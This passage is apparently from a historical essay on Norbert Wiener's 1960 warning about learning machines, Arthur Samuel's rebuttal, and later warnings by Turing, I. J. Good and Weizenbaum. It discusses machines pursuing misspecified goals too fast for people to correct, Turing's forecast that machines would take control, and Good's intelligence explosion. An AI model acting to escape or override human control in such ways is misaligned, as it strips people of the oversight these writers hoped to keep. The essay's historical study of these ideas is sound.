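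Wiener also compared intelligent machines to slaves. An owner wants a slave to be intelligent enough to help and also obedient, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". Wiener thought clever Greek slaves must often have controlled their duller Roman masters. As machines became more capable, he wrote, the domination Butler had foreseen came nearer.

The slave paradox differs from the bottle factory example because a slave has wishes of his own and may use his intelligence to get around his master. The factory, which has no wishes, does harm by doing exactly what its owner asked. Wiener discussed both dangers without separating them, which made his article easier to attack.

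Wiener was less alarmed than some of these passages suggest. He thought the brain would remain superior to machines at some level for a long time, and he did not ask anyone to stop building them. He ended by criticizing the "naive assumption" that the faster people put new powers to use, the better.

### Samuel's refutation

Samuel answered that a machine "is not a genie". He wrote that it does not work by magic or possess a will, and that apart from an occasional malfunction "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* omits the words "Wiener to the contrary" from this passage, but Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer* includes them. Samuel was deliberately defending the belief that Wiener had attributed to the man in the street.

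Samuel held that any intentions a machine may seem to have are the programmer's own, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them under rules the programmer has specified. Anyone who believed otherwise, he argued, had to believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

Whether this refutes Wiener depends on what it means to put something into a machine. The final weights in the checkers program followed from Samuel's instructions and the games it played, so in one sense he had put everything in. But he did not know the weights beforehand, and if he had, the program would not have needed to learn them. Wiener's first premise is only that the makers do not foresee the strategy, so it and Samuel's statement can both be true.

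Denying that the machine has a will does not protect the owner of the bottle factory either. Samuel's own remark about subsidiary intentions describes how the trouble could arise. A machine told to make as many bottles as possible might derive an intention to keep ordering glass, and it would then bankrupt its owner while following his rules perfectly.

Samuel's reply works much better against the slave paradox. If a machine has only the aims that people give it, there is no reason to expect it to resist them as a slave might. Wiener had invited this reply by bringing in Butler and by using certain fairy tales. In one, a genie has sworn to kill the fisherman who frees him, which takes a will. The sorcerer's apprentice, however, nearly drowns only because a broom keeps carrying water as he told it to.

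Samuel's choice between believing in magic and believing that people are mechanical was also less decisive than he thought, because some leading researchers were willing to accept the second. Burck reported in Fortune (*Will the computer outwit man?*, 1964) that Newell and Simon argued a person is no more and no less determinate than a computer.

### Samuel's strongest case

Burck also gave a fuller account of Samuel's position, the best parts of which do not depend on free will. Samuel said his program beat him because of its memory, accuracy and speed, not because it contained any knowledge that people could not have. In a few seconds, it did a "detailed but unimaginative" analysis that would take a person years.

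Samuel expected programs to change their own rules, and even the way they changed them. He also expected machines to program other machines or design more powerful ones. But he argued that people would have to show machines how to do all this, which would require a greater understanding than people yet had. He concluded that human control would grow along with the machines' abilities.

On this view, giving a machine the wrong goal is an ordinary mistake, like setting a thermostat to the wrong temperature, and the remedy is to give better instructions. A thermostat also works while its owner is asleep, and nobody thinks it has escaped control. Samuel could also point to a real program that had never harmed anyone, whereas Wiener's disasters were imaginary or came from stories.

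Samuel allowed one possible exception, a machine as complex as the brain that acted independently of people. He guessed that the chance of building a reasonable copy was about the same as the chance of every American having a heart attack on the same night. Burck added an estimate that the parts would cost more than $1 quintillion, at 5 cents for each nerve cell and 1 cent for each connection. But the article's own figures give a total of about $10.5 billion, roughly a hundred-millionth of that estimate. Ten billion cells would cost $500 million, and their connections, at an average of 100 per cell, would cost $10 billion. Samuel's doubts did not depend on this estimate, because they rested mainly on how little anyone knew about the brain's wiring.

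Samuel weakens his case by conceding Wiener's second premise. If an analysis takes a machine seconds and a person years, nobody can check it before the machine acts. This would matter a great deal in a war, but not in checkers, where the programmer can lose a game and study it afterwards.

The thermostat is not a close comparison for a war game either. Its owner can state the temperature he wants as a single number and will soon notice a mistake. Nobody can easily write down everything a country wants from a war, and there may be no second chance to correct how the game is scored.

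### Learning with matchboxes

People can know how to make a machine learn without knowing what it will learn, which is a further difficulty for Samuel's claim that control grows with understanding. Gardner (1962), in *How to build a game-learning machine and then teach it to play*, showed readers of Scientific American how to see this for themselves. He borrowed the method from Donald Michie, a biologist at the University of Edinburgh who had taught about 300 matchboxes to play tic-tac-toe.

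Gardner invented a smaller game called hexapawn, with three chess pawns on each side of a nine-square board. The machine consisted of 24 matchboxes. Each box showed one position and contained a colored bead or candy for every legal move. The human player moved first, found the box that matched the board, and took out a bead without looking. Its color gave the machine's move. Whenever the machine lost, the player removed the bead for its last move, so the machine could not repeat that mistake.

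In a typical series of 36 games, the machine lost 11 and had learned to play perfectly by the end. Gardner urged readers not to analyze hexapawn before building the machine. They could therefore make a perfect player without knowing how to play perfectly themselves, even though the matchboxes clearly had no will.

An owner could still open the boxes and read the whole strategy in a few minutes. Large programs were harder to inspect, and Gardner thought a programmer would soon no longer know "what sort of circuit his machine contains". He also pointed out that many learning machines used random choices. Most physicists believed that if these choices depended on radioactive decay, nobody could predict the machine's behavior even in principle.

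Gardner took Wiener seriously, citing him as an example of someone who understood computers and still feared they would get out of hand. According to Gardner, Wiener feared that governments would hand complex decisions to game-playing machines, which might then push everyone into a suicidal war. Gardner thought the greatest threat of unpredictable behavior came from machines that did "what they have learned to do" instead of what people had told them to do.

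### Did Wiener exaggerate?

Wiener's article was right about checkers but less accurate about chess. He wrote that learning machines already played "a fair amateur game". Two years later Gardner knew of several chess programs but none that learned from its games. In 1964, according to Burck, no chess program could play much better than an advanced novice. That may be close to a fair amateur game, but Wiener seems to have been wrong that these programs learned. The mistake hardly weakens his argument, because its first premise required only one learning program that could beat its author.

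Some of Wiener's friends who worked on computer chess expected a machine to reach master strength in 10 to 25 years. Wiener passed on their estimate without endorsing it because he was not a chess expert. Simon had been bolder in 1957, when he predicted that a computer would be world champion within ten years. A computer called Belle earned the American title of master in 1983, within the range Wiener's friends had given.

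In another paper, "The Brain and the Machine", Wiener wrote that chess machines could answer a master's moves with the textbook replies until some point in the middle game. Hubert Dreyfus, an MIT philosopher and critic of artificial intelligence, quoted this as an example of the field's boasting. Papert (1968) answered him in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, in a section titled "Norbert Wiener Exaggerates".

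The title is ironic, because Papert was defending Wiener. Dreyfus had left out the next sentence, in which Wiener said that when the machines go wrong they "go very wrong and commit absurdities". Papert added that Wiener had been contrasting chess programs with checkers programs, which were much stronger.

But Wiener probably did exaggerate about checkers. In the passage Papert quoted, he said that people already recognized the programs' play, up to the end game, as better than a checkers master's. Samuel's 1959 paper claimed only that his program could beat the person who wrote it, and Gardner called its game fair. Wiener's *Science* article also claimed only that the programs could beat the people who wrote them, and it noted that they were clumsy in the end game.

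Papert concluded that the incident was unimportant because Wiener "is not a leader in programmed Artificial Intelligence". This was a fair judgment of Wiener's scientific authority, since Wiener had not written any of the programs he discussed. Papert made it to stop Dreyfus from blaming the whole field for Wiener's remark. He was not discussing the warning in *Science*, and he himself said that advanced robots would bring "grave social and psychological problems". Still, a reader who accepted his description of Wiener could easily have given the warning less weight.

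### The press and other replies

Newspapers simplified the dispute. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist*, a reprint of the Pessimists Archive essay, shows one story about Wiener headlined "Machines That Think Held Evil". In response, another paper ran the headline "IBM Experts Say Electronic Brains Offer No Threat To Taking Over Man's World" in 1960.

Wiener had warned that machines might be too fast and too literal-minded, not that they were evil. The headlines turned this into a question of whether machines wanted to take over, the version of his warning that was easiest for Samuel to answer. But Wiener was partly to blame, because he had brought up Butler's prediction himself and said it was coming nearer.

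According to Pessimists Archive, a project that collects old alarms about technology, some coverage presented Wiener as a better-educated Samuel Butler, and the press took him seriously because he was an expert. Time had been rude about him in January 1950, calling him a "stormy petrel" who looked more like a puffin and mentioning that some detractors thought his interests ranged too widely.

People had practical reasons to pay attention to automation. Hong (2004), in *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, notes that American manufacturers used seven general-purpose digital computers in 1951 and about 7,500 ten years later. He regards Wiener's article as a symbol of a new way of thinking about people and machines. In 1961 Felicia Lamport made fun of the new fear of machines in a poem, "A Sigh for Cybernetics", in which machines disobey their makers until scientists worry that "they'll make mincemeat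 of Wieners".

*Science* later published a similar warning by the psychologist Arthur Kobler and David Johnson, who was at the University of Washington. They worried that military computers would react too quickly for the people nominally in charge to make any judgment, which is close to Wiener's second and third premises. They also thought people might use the machines to avoid responsibility. For example, a computer could plot a highway's route from physical measurements without accounting for how ugly the road would be.

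Burck called Johnson and Kobler's case one-sided and said it came from "supposition and extrapolation" instead of experience. Some computer specialists complained that Johnson and Kobler assumed computer owners were stupid or wanted to destroy themselves. But Burck also thought the pair had a valid point, and wrote that military experts were already studying the problem of speed. The complaint about a lack of experience applies equally to Wiener, who had no record of accidents to show his readers.

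### "An almost paranoid obsession"

Samuel returned to the subject in 1981 in comments on some of Wiener's older papers for a collected edition. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) praised an essay he dated to 1952 as mostly "level-headed" and contrasted it with later papers such as the *Science* article. He wrote that Wiener later developed "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation". Samuel thought it ironic that Wiener had not lived to see that his fears were "largely unjustified".

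By 1981 some evidence supported Samuel. Computers had become very useful without taking control of anyone, and the automatic factory Wiener had imagined still did not fully exist. But Wiener's 1960 warning gave no date and concerned machines that nobody had yet built, so twenty-one years without a catastrophe was weaker evidence against it than it would have been against a claim that one was near.

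Samuel's comments also contain a good explanation of why Wiener changed his mind. Samuel wrote that the early essay was calm partly because Wiener believed computers would always be far simpler than the brain. Wiener had not foreseen how quickly they would become faster, cheaper and more complex, and by 1981 engineers expected to put a million circuit elements on a chip one centimeter square. If Samuel's explanation is right, Wiener had good reason to be less calm after a program learned to beat its author at checkers.

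The two papers are also more alike than Samuel suggested. Years before Samuel's refutation, Wiener had written in the essay Samuel admired that the danger of machines lay in "our own stupidities and shortcomings", not in any independent will. The owner of the bottle factory is in danger for the same reason. Samuel himself quoted the passage from the essay in 1981.

Samuel's central argument in 1960 was not personal. He claimed that machines have no will and do only what people instruct them to do, which would apply to any author who disagreed with him, although his remark about believing in magic was rude. He gave Fortune much the same reasons in 1964. By 1981, seventeen years after Wiener's death, the language was harsher and the objection had become personal, since "almost paranoid" describes Wiener's state of mind rather than his argument.

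Samuel may already have thought in 1960 that Wiener was obsessed and not said so. But from the start he had a technical reason to disagree, drawn from his own work on the program. His disagreement with the warnings more likely led him to see Wiener as obsessed than the reverse.

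## God and Golem, Inc. and Wiener's two reputations

In his last book, *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener returned to his disagreement with Samuel. He did not mention Samuel's reply in *Science*, but he answered its main argument. He granted that in one sense a designer builds all of a machine's unexpected intelligence into it. But he wrote that if Samuel had foreseen all the new habits of his checkers program, Samuel should have had no difficulty beating it. In fact, the program defeated Samuel fairly consistently for a time, until he had studied and practiced checkers a little more.

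This argument is not quite sound. Samuel could have known exactly how the program chose its moves and still lost to it, because it could examine far more positions than he could.

The book is less than a hundred pages long and grew out of lectures that Wiener gave in 1962 at Yale and near Paris. Its title refers to the golem, a clay figure that a rabbi of Prague is said to have brought to life. Wiener chose three subjects that he thought were related to religion: machines that learn, machines that reproduce themselves, and the division of work between machines and people.

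Learning machines raised the religious question of whether a creator can play a real game against his own creature. In the Book of Job and *Paradise Lost*, God contends with the Devil, whom he made. Wiener argued that the contest is a sham if God is literally all-powerful, and that God might lose if it is real. Samuel had already lost to the checkers program he wrote. The comparison shows that Wiener was attacking the assumption that a maker must always be superior to what he makes, though it adds no evidence about machines.

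### Machines that copy themselves

Wiener then described how a machine could make a copy that behaved like the original, whether or not the two looked alike. He had published the mathematics in the 1961 edition of *Cybernetics*. He defined a machine as any device that turns incoming messages into outgoing ones, so copying one meant reproducing its response to every possible message.

Wiener's method begins by feeding random electrical noise into the machine to be copied, which he called a black box because nobody needs to know what is inside. Over a long enough time, the noise comes close to every possible message. The same noise goes into a set of white boxes, simple circuits whose workings the engineer does know. The engineer designs them so that the square of each circuit's output averages 1 and the product of any two different circuits' outputs averages 0.

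Suppose the black box behaves like 3 times white box A minus 2 times white box B. Multiplying its output by A's output and averaging gives 3 × 1 − 2 × 0 = 3. Doing the same with B gives 3 × 0 − 2 × 1 = −2. If these two results automatically set the dials that control A and B, the white boxes together become a working copy of the black box. A complicated machine would need many more white boxes, and the copy would be approximate. That copy could serve as the model for another, so small errors would pass down the generations, as inherited variations do in evolution.

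Wiener called this an existence proof, meaning it showed only that such copying was possible. Someone would have to build the noise source and the white boxes beforehand, and the black box would supply only the settings. He compared these prebuilt parts to the nutrients from which a gene assembles its copies. He expected the idea to offend people's pride, as Darwin's had, but he did not predict that machines would multiply out of control, so this part of the book contains no new warning.

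### Gadget worshipers

In 1950 Wiener had predicted that people would try to hand their responsibility to machines. In *God and Golem*, he tried to explain why, and called the people most likely to do it gadget worshipers. He wrote that some engineers and managers are impatient with people because people are unpredictable. They choose meek subordinates, and are delighted to find that a machine is faster and never talks back. Wiener knew the type best from American business but thought it existed under communism too.

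Wiener thought others wanted to escape blame for dangerous decisions, and so might leave them to chance, to a superior's orders, or to a machine "which one cannot fully understand but which has a presumed objectivity". He compared this to giving some members of a firing squad blank cartridges, so that no soldier can be sure he killed the prisoner. He also mentioned the defense of Adolf Eichmann, the Nazi official who had organized the deportation of Jews and said he was following orders. Wiener expected the official who started the next atomic war to ease his conscience in a similar way.

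Wiener admitted that this motive was hard to establish in any particular case, and he did not name an official who had used a computer to avoid responsibility. In 1964 this was still a guess, though a reasonable one, since people do look for ways to share or avoid blame.

### Why a fail-safe was not enough

Engineers answered fears of this kind with the fail-safe device, which makes a machine break down harmlessly. A pump, for example, can empty itself when it fails instead of exploding. Wiener thought such devices were useful against a danger already understood, but of very little value against one that nobody had recognized. He added that people might not notice a remote threat to the whole human race until it was upon them.

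Wiener preferred to keep people inside the feedback loop. When people pursue a goal themselves, they compare their progress with what they expected and can turn back. If nobody can inspect a machine until it has finished, its designer has to foresee every step. Wiener said he would hate to ride in the first automobile that steered itself by photoelectric cells unless it had a handle that let him take over. The handle would work even against a danger the designer had never imagined, provided the passenger saw it in time. It would not help with the machines he had described in 1960, which acted faster than people could follow.

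Translation was Wiener's most detailed example of how people and machines could work together. He did not believe that linguists could write complete rules for a good translation, so he proposed that an expert translator teach the machine by correcting its exercises. The expert might also choose from several versions of a sentence produced by the machine.

A second machine could test the translation by translating it back into the original language. Wiener thought a good translation had to pass this test, but that passing might not be enough. For instance, if the first machine translates the bank of a river with the Danish word *bank*, which means a bank for money, the second will turn it back into the English "bank", and nobody will notice the mistake.

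Wiener wanted a similar arrangement for medical diagnosis, because he expected that a machine working without a doctor would sooner or later cause many deaths. McCarthy later complained that Wiener had few concrete proposals. This was a reasonable criticism of what Wiener said about unemployment, but he had made a fairly definite proposal for learning machines.

### The U.S. News interview

Wiener gave a simpler account of the danger in *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview that U.S. News & World Report published on 24 February 1964, three weeks before his death. Asked whether computers might someday get the upper hand, he said there was "definitely" such a danger if people did not take a realistic attitude. He called the danger "essentially intellectual laziness". He said that some people worshiped machines while others were unwilling to make decisions, and that both left too much to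 the computer. He added that if people turned out to be less smart than their machines, it would be suicide and not assassination.

This version of the warning largely avoids Samuel's objection that machines have no will. Wiener did not mention Samuel Butler or rebellious slaves, and said machines obviously would not declare war "unless we create a setup by which they will". He still thought machines would not learn more than people for a long time, if ever.

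Some of his answers had little support. He said people used computers intelligently in 10 percent of cases, but did not explain where the figure came from. When the interviewer asked for examples of badly used automation, he replied that this was not his field. He had no doubt that someone was considering using learning machines to decide when to start a nuclear war, but his only reason was that such ideas were current. He also had a hunch that within about a decade computers would store data in substances related to genes, which did not happen.

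His advice on nuclear war was more sensible. He wanted computers to be used to work out what would happen if leaders pushed the button in many circumstances, and especially when they should not push it.

U.S. News & World Report introduced Wiener as one of the world's foremost computer experts, a much higher rank than Papert would give him four years later. The magazine also quoted Robert Fano, who directed a large computer project at MIT and compared the computer to a knife, which is dangerous in irresponsible hands but which nobody would ban. He said that stopping computers would be like trying to stop a river from flowing to the sea. Wiener agreed that nobody could undo the invention, and compared it to the fruit that Adam and Eve ate. But he feared machines that, unlike a knife, would keep working after their owner had left.

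### Reviews of the book

*God and Golem, Inc.* came out just after Wiener's death, and its reviewers were kind to him. J. Michael Crichton, a student who later wrote *Jurassic Park*, reviewed it for The Harvard Crimson in *Norbert Wiener On Man and His Machine* and called it "both fascinating and frustrating". He compared Wiener to a mountain goat leaping from peak to peak, because Wiener left out the connections between his ideas. He also complained that readers without advanced mathematics could not understand many of the points, although Wiener had written the book for them. Crichton called the discussion controversial but disputed none of the warnings.

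Moray reviewed the 1965 London edition of *God and Golem, Inc.* for *New Blackfriars*, a Dominican journal, and highly recommended it. He thought Wiener's God had only a distant connection with the God of Christian theologians, but blamed the theologians for writing in a language no one else could understand. He wrote that Wiener cared passionately about the misuse of cybernetics and about people handing responsibility to machines. He also predicted that people would see Wiener as the man responsible for "the development of artificial intelligence", though McCarthy had chosen the name "artificial intelligence" partly to avoid Wiener.

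The mathematician Hans Freudenthal was much harsher. In *Wiener, Norbert*, a biographical dictionary entry, he dismissed *God and Golem* in a single line as a more suitable swan song for "a lesser mathematician than Wiener". He did not say whether the book's warnings were right, but he had just criticized the errors and poor organization of *Cybernetics*, so he probably meant that the last book, too, fell far below Wiener's mathematics.

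### The medal and the book award

President Johnson awarded Wiener the National Medal of Science on 13 January 1964. The citation, which Segal reprints, praised his "marvelously versatile contributions" in pure and applied mathematics and his bold work in engineering and biology. It did not mention automation or the responsibility of scientists. The omission is little evidence of what the government thought of his warnings, because the medal is for research and a president was unlikely to praise Wiener for refusing to help with the government's weapons.

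Wiener hesitated to accept the medal because he worried that it would weaken his independence. He had disliked honors long before he refused military work. According to Segal, he wrote to Frank Jewett, the president of the National Academy of Sciences, in September 1941 that medals and prizes were "an abomination". He did not want to belong to any scientific organization with more than one grade of membership. Jewett sent a friendly reply suggesting that he could do more good by staying, but the Academy accepted his resignation that October. Wiener had not yet made his warnings about machines, so they had nothing to do with his absence from the Academy.

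In 1965 *God and Golem* won the National Book Award in science, philosophy and religion. The award honored Wiener's warnings, or at least the book that contained them, though sympathy for an author who had recently died may have helped. The two awards suggest that Wiener had one reputation as a scientist and another as a writer on the dangers of machines, but they do not show that admirers of his science looked down on his writing.

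### The prodigy and the campus legend

Newspapers had been interested in Wiener since he was a child. In October 1906, when he was eleven, the New York World printed a large picture of him under the headline "The Most Remarkable Boy in the World", according to Technology and Society's *Reintroducing Wiener*.

Norman Levinson, who had known Wiener since 1933 and was his student and later his colleague, describes the unhappier side of this childhood in *Wiener's Life*. He writes that Wiener's father, a demanding and hot-tempered man, took him out of school at seven and taught him at home. Forty years later, Wiener's eyes still filled with tears when he was depressed and talked about reciting his lessons. Throughout his career, Wiener doubted that other mathematicians, especially Americans, valued his work. Levinson thought these doubts were unwarranted but very real to Wiener.

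Levinson had seen these depressions himself, so he is a better witness to them than later biographers. Contrary to part of the legend, he did not consider Wiener a prodigy in mathematics, because Wiener failed to understand a course on complex functions at Cornell when he was about sixteen. Levinson thought he had been a prodigy in engineering, because as a student at Tufts he had thought of two excellent electrical devices and tried to build them with a friend.

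Several people who met Wiener described how much he talked. In a 1964 essay for The New York Review of Books, the philosopher Stephen Toulmin called him "the most peculiar American in my experience" and nearly called his conversation a monologue. He also wrote that Wiener's air of self-importance was so extreme it was a joy to observe (passage quoted in Brink, 2023, *Norbert Wiener*).

The Times obituary *Men, Machines and Mathematics* includes a tribute by the British mathematician D. G. Kendall. He once saw Wiener late at night at an Oxford college, talking endlessly to spellbound undergraduates. But Kendall also knew people who found Wiener's company unwelcome. Wiener could snore through a lecture and then ask an awkward question about it, or give a distinguished dinner companion unasked-for advice on the companion's own subject.

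The idea that Wiener quarreled over credit has less support. In his memoir, Segal says Wiener cared a good deal about how his achievements compared with other people's, but the examples he gives are peaceful. Wiener independently discovered what are now called Banach spaces, after the Polish mathematician Stefan Banach. He wrote a first paper on them and then seemed content to leave the subject to others. Segal himself told Wiener that the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov had published on prediction theory, and he mentions no dispute over it.

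The most famous story about Wiener is harder to trust. He stops to talk to a colleague halfway between his office and the faculty club, then asks which way he had been walking. The colleague points, and Wiener is pleased to learn that he has already had lunch. Segal says this happened more than once, but he does not name the colleague or claim to have been there, and the story could be told about any absentminded professor. Four decades after Wiener's death, MIT Technology Review wrote that he could pick his nose while lecturing, and in the same sentence praised his determination to behave ethically.

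### Jokes and alarm in print

Wiener's appearance was so well known that an advertiser could use it without naming him. Kendall recalled in The Times that in 1951 he saw a billboard on an Illinois highway with an unmistakable portrait of Wiener and the slogan "The switch is to the Courier".

Felicia Lamport's 1961 comic poem also depended on Wiener's fame, because her joke about machines making mincemeat of "Wieners" works only if readers recognize the name. She did not have to answer his argument and could turn it into a story about disobedient machines taking revenge, which was much easier to laugh at than one about machines that follow their instructions too exactly.

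Fortune's 1964 article on whether computers would outwit people did not mention Wiener. Burck began it with the sorcerer's apprentice, Frankenstein's monster and the androids in "bombastic" science fiction magazines. Wiener had used the apprentice's story to show the danger of incomplete instructions, but Burck used it to show that people had always had such fears. He also called one group that warned of mass unemployment "offbeat" and noisy. The mockery was not aimed at Wiener, but it could make the fears seem a little silly before readers reached any argument against them.

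Burck also offered arguments. One fear he discussed was that computers would tempt people to give up making important decisions, which is close to what Wiener meant by gadget worship. He replied that nothing would make a company more vulnerable to smart competitors than leaving its judgment to a machine. This is a good answer for business, where one company can fail and the others can learn from it, but not for nuclear war.

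### Did admirers of the mathematics dismiss the warnings?

Steve Heims spent several years asking mathematicians and scientists what they thought of Wiener's social concerns, and his findings are the best-known evidence that scientists admired Wiener's mathematics but dismissed his social views. *Norbert Wiener and the Counter-Tradition to the Dream of Mastery* (Technology and Society, 2017) quotes the answer Heims considered typical. The respondent called Wiener a great mathematician but also an eccentric who went outside his expertise when he began talking about society and the responsibility of scientists, at which point "I just couldn't take him seriously".

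Like Heims's 1989 introduction, the quotation names nobody and does not show how many people agreed. The answer also mixes a judgment of Wiener as an eccentric with a judgment of his qualifications. A colleague could have thought him sensible and still preferred to hear about society from a sociologist. The answer is not about learning machines, either. Wiener knew more about feedback and prediction than almost anyone, so it was harder to say that he was outside his field when he discussed how such machines might go wrong.

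Kendall admired both Wiener's mathematics and his warnings. He wrote in The Times that "many were disbelieving and contemptuous" when Wiener wrote about a second industrial revolution in the late 1940s, but that its effects were now visible on all sides. This is valuable testimony from a mathematician that some people did treat Wiener's predictions with contempt, and that they did so before his break with McCulloch and before *The Human Use of Human Beings*. Kendall does not say why, and they may simply not have believed that the machines would come so soon.

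In other tributes, mathematicians mostly kept to mathematics. Segal spends many pages on Wiener's theorems but says only briefly that his social ideas influenced world culture and that moral philosophy was among his favorite subjects, without explaining what Wiener warned about. The National Academy publishes such memoirs mainly to record scientific work, so the omission looks more like a lack of interest than contempt. Brink notes that Levinson regarded most of Wiener's work on cybernetics as not mathematical, which put it outside Levinson's subject but did not imply that it was wrong.

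Segal reports that Wiener's outspokenness sometimes led to "reservations and misunderstandings". He adds that Wiener received fewer invitations to outstanding academic positions than his early work deserved, and that antisemitism may have been part of the reason, as Wiener believed. Freudenthal says that Wiener never got over the lack of interest from other American universities, particularly Harvard. Some of his sense of being an outsider therefore came from his career as a mathematician rather than from the reception of his warnings.

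Toulmin, who was not a mathematician, rated Wiener's ideas above his early research. He wrote that Wiener had built "a solid though unspectacular reputation" before the Second World War, and he placed Wiener's importance in the history of ideas. Peter Lax, a mathematician at New York University, objected in an October 1964 letter to The New York Review of Books, calling the mathematics "breathtakingly new and powerful". He thought Wiener's eminence had undoubtedly led people in other fields, such as cybernetics, to treat his contributions with great respect. If so, Wiener's scientific authority got him a hearing that a less famous author would not have had.

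In the same month, Jason Epstein, Wiener's friend and publisher, wrote to The New York Review of Books that Toulmin had missed how single-minded Wiener's work was. Wiener had looked for order in the random motion of particles and later in the path of a dodging airplane, and had liked to point out the connection himself. Epstein admitted that he was no mathematician, but the mathematicians' tributes also recognized this link. It would make the line between Wiener's field and the rest of his work less clear than Heims's typical answer assumed.

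Freudenthal comes closest to the attitude that Heims described, since he admired the mathematics and dismissed the last book. But he did not dismiss it out of dislike for Wiener, whom he called fundamentally good-natured and whose self-praise he found playful and "never offensive". His main complaint was that Wiener wrote chaotically, including in his mathematical books. He also recalled that few reviewers, if any, had seriously criticized *Cybernetics* when it appeared, because mathematicians were then more interested in its ideas than in its mistakes.

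## Similar warnings from people of different standing

The typical scientist Heims describes said he could not take Wiener seriously outside mathematics. If such reactions explain why researchers set aside his warnings about machines, similar warnings should have had more effect from people with better reputations or closer ties to those building the machines. Alan Turing, the statistician I. J. Good and the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum gave such warnings between 1951 and 1976. None of them had broken with McCulloch or become the public face of the cybernetics fad. The effect of their warnings is easiest to judge by whether experts answered them and whether researchers changed what they built.

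### Turing on the radio

Turing gave his warning in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for The '51 Society. On this BBC program, made in Manchester, a guest gave a talk and a panel discussed it. The regular panelists included the philosopher Michael Polanyi and two mathematicians who had worked with Turing during the war, Max Newman and Peter Hilton.

Turing expected thinking machines, once built, to outstrip human abilities before long. They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He concluded that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*. *Mocking AI Panic*, an article about such fears, quotes his 1951 estimate that the prospect was "remote" but "not astronomically remote", and would almost certainly arrive within a thousand years if it came at all.

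Wiener also cited Butler in 1960, but his main argument needed only a fast machine with the wrong goal. Turing's argument relied on machines becoming cleverer than people, and he did not explain why a clever machine would want control. Samuel's objection that a machine has no will of its own would therefore have damaged Turing's argument more than it did Wiener's.

Few people had more authority on the subject than Turing. In 1936 he had worked out the theory of what computers can do, and at Manchester he was using one of the first electronic ones. His wartime codebreaking would have added to his reputation, but it was still secret.

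There is no known reply to Turing's warning about control. Listeners may not have known how seriously to take it. The logician Robin Gandy, a friend, remembered Turing reading parts of his 1950 paper on machine intelligence aloud with a smile, and sometimes a giggle. In that paper, which many more researchers read, Turing dismissed the fear of thinking machines, saying that people who felt it needed consolation more than refutation. He died in 1954, at forty-one, so he had little time to develop the warning.

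The founders of artificial intelligence followed Turing on method, and McCarthy still gave him credit for it in 1980. They did not take up his warning, but he gave it in a British radio talk that American researchers may never have come across.

### Good's last invention

Good had been the chief statistician in Turing's codebreaking team. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of the cleverest person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good predicted an "intelligence explosion" that would leave people far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep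 it under control.

Gizmodo's *Why a Superintelligent Machine May Be the Last Thing We* calls Good's argument a simple and elegant proof, but the argument shows only that a machine could improve on itself, not that the improvements would stay the same size. If every machine designs a successor 10 percent better than itself, the machines after fifty generations will be 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117, times as good as the first. But if improvements become harder to find and the gains halve each time, from 10 percent to 5 percent to 2.5 percent and so on, no machine will ever be more than about 21 percent better than the first.

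The paper was also only partly a warning. Good opened it by saying that human survival depended on building such a machine soon. He thought designers would first need to understand the brain or human thought better, and he proposed a theory of how groups of nerve cells store meaning and memories.

Good had presented his ideas to specialists before he published them. In his acknowledgments, reprinted in flyingpenguin's blog post *Good 1964*, he mentions a conference at a neuropsychiatric institute in Los Angeles in October 1962 and the artificial intelligence sessions of an engineers' meeting in January 1963. The paper came out in the technical series Advances in Computers. At the time, Good held research posts at Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory, according to History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*. In the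 acknowledgments he also thanked a typist at IDA, presumably the Institute for Defense Analyses, which did research for the Pentagon. If so, he had the kind of military connection that Wiener had given up in 1947.

You On AI's *I. J. Good* reports that the paper attracted little attention for years. The web page is unsigned and is weak evidence by itself, but there is no well-known reply to the paper from the 1960s that would contradict it. Good's career did not suffer. He moved to Virginia Tech in 1967 and advised Stanley Kubrick on supercomputers for the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

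Other experts could accept Good's premise without sharing his concern about control, as Samuel did in Fortune in 1964.

### Weizenbaum's book

Weizenbaum worked much closer to artificial intelligence than Wiener had. IEEE Computer Society's *Joseph Weizenbaum* lists him as a professor of computer science at MIT from 1970 and a fellow of the American Association for the Advancement of Science. He was best known for ELIZA, a mid-1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World's First Chatbot Dedicated His Life*, ELIZA looked for a keyword in what a person typed and applied a rule attached to it. A sentence of the form "I am blah" became "How long have you been blah", whatever "blah" meant. If no rule fitted, it typed something like "please go on".

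People who tried ELIZA often responded as if it understood them, and this alarmed Weizenbaum. He recalled that his secretary asked him to leave the room so she could continue her conversation in private. Kenneth Colby, a Stanford psychiatrist who had worked with him, thought such programs could treat patients. Weizenbaum considered the idea obscene and later said his break with other researchers began with this dispute.

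He was already uneasy in 1965, when he told a RAND symposium that computers were "potentially dangerous instruments" and that computer professionals had to learn to refuse some kinds of work (quoted in Loeb, 2021, *The Lamp and the Lighthouse*).

Weizenbaum developed this view in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), arguing that people should not give computers certain tasks, particularly those that demand wisdom, even if computers could do them. He also feared that managers, doctors and officials would stop feeling responsible for decisions made by programs that nobody fully understood. Wiener had said much the same about gadget worshipers. But Weizenbaum worried mainly about misuse and the decline of human judgment, and much less about a machine escaping its owner's control.

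### McCarthy's attack

McCarthy, who had moved from MIT to Stanford, called the book "moralistic and incoherent" and accused Weizenbaum of a "more-human-than-thou" attitude, according to Smithsonian magazine. Weizenbaum wrote in *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976) that McCarthy repeatedly traced the book's positions to the "new left" and warned outsiders that a struggle over appointments and tenure at MIT had motivated the book. Weizenbaum called the tenure charge "bizarre and absurd" and compared the political one to calling someone a "commie".

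In these remarks, McCarthy tried to discount the book because of who had written it and why. He did this more openly than in anything he is known to have written about Wiener's warnings, and he did it to a well-placed computer scientist whom he knew personally.

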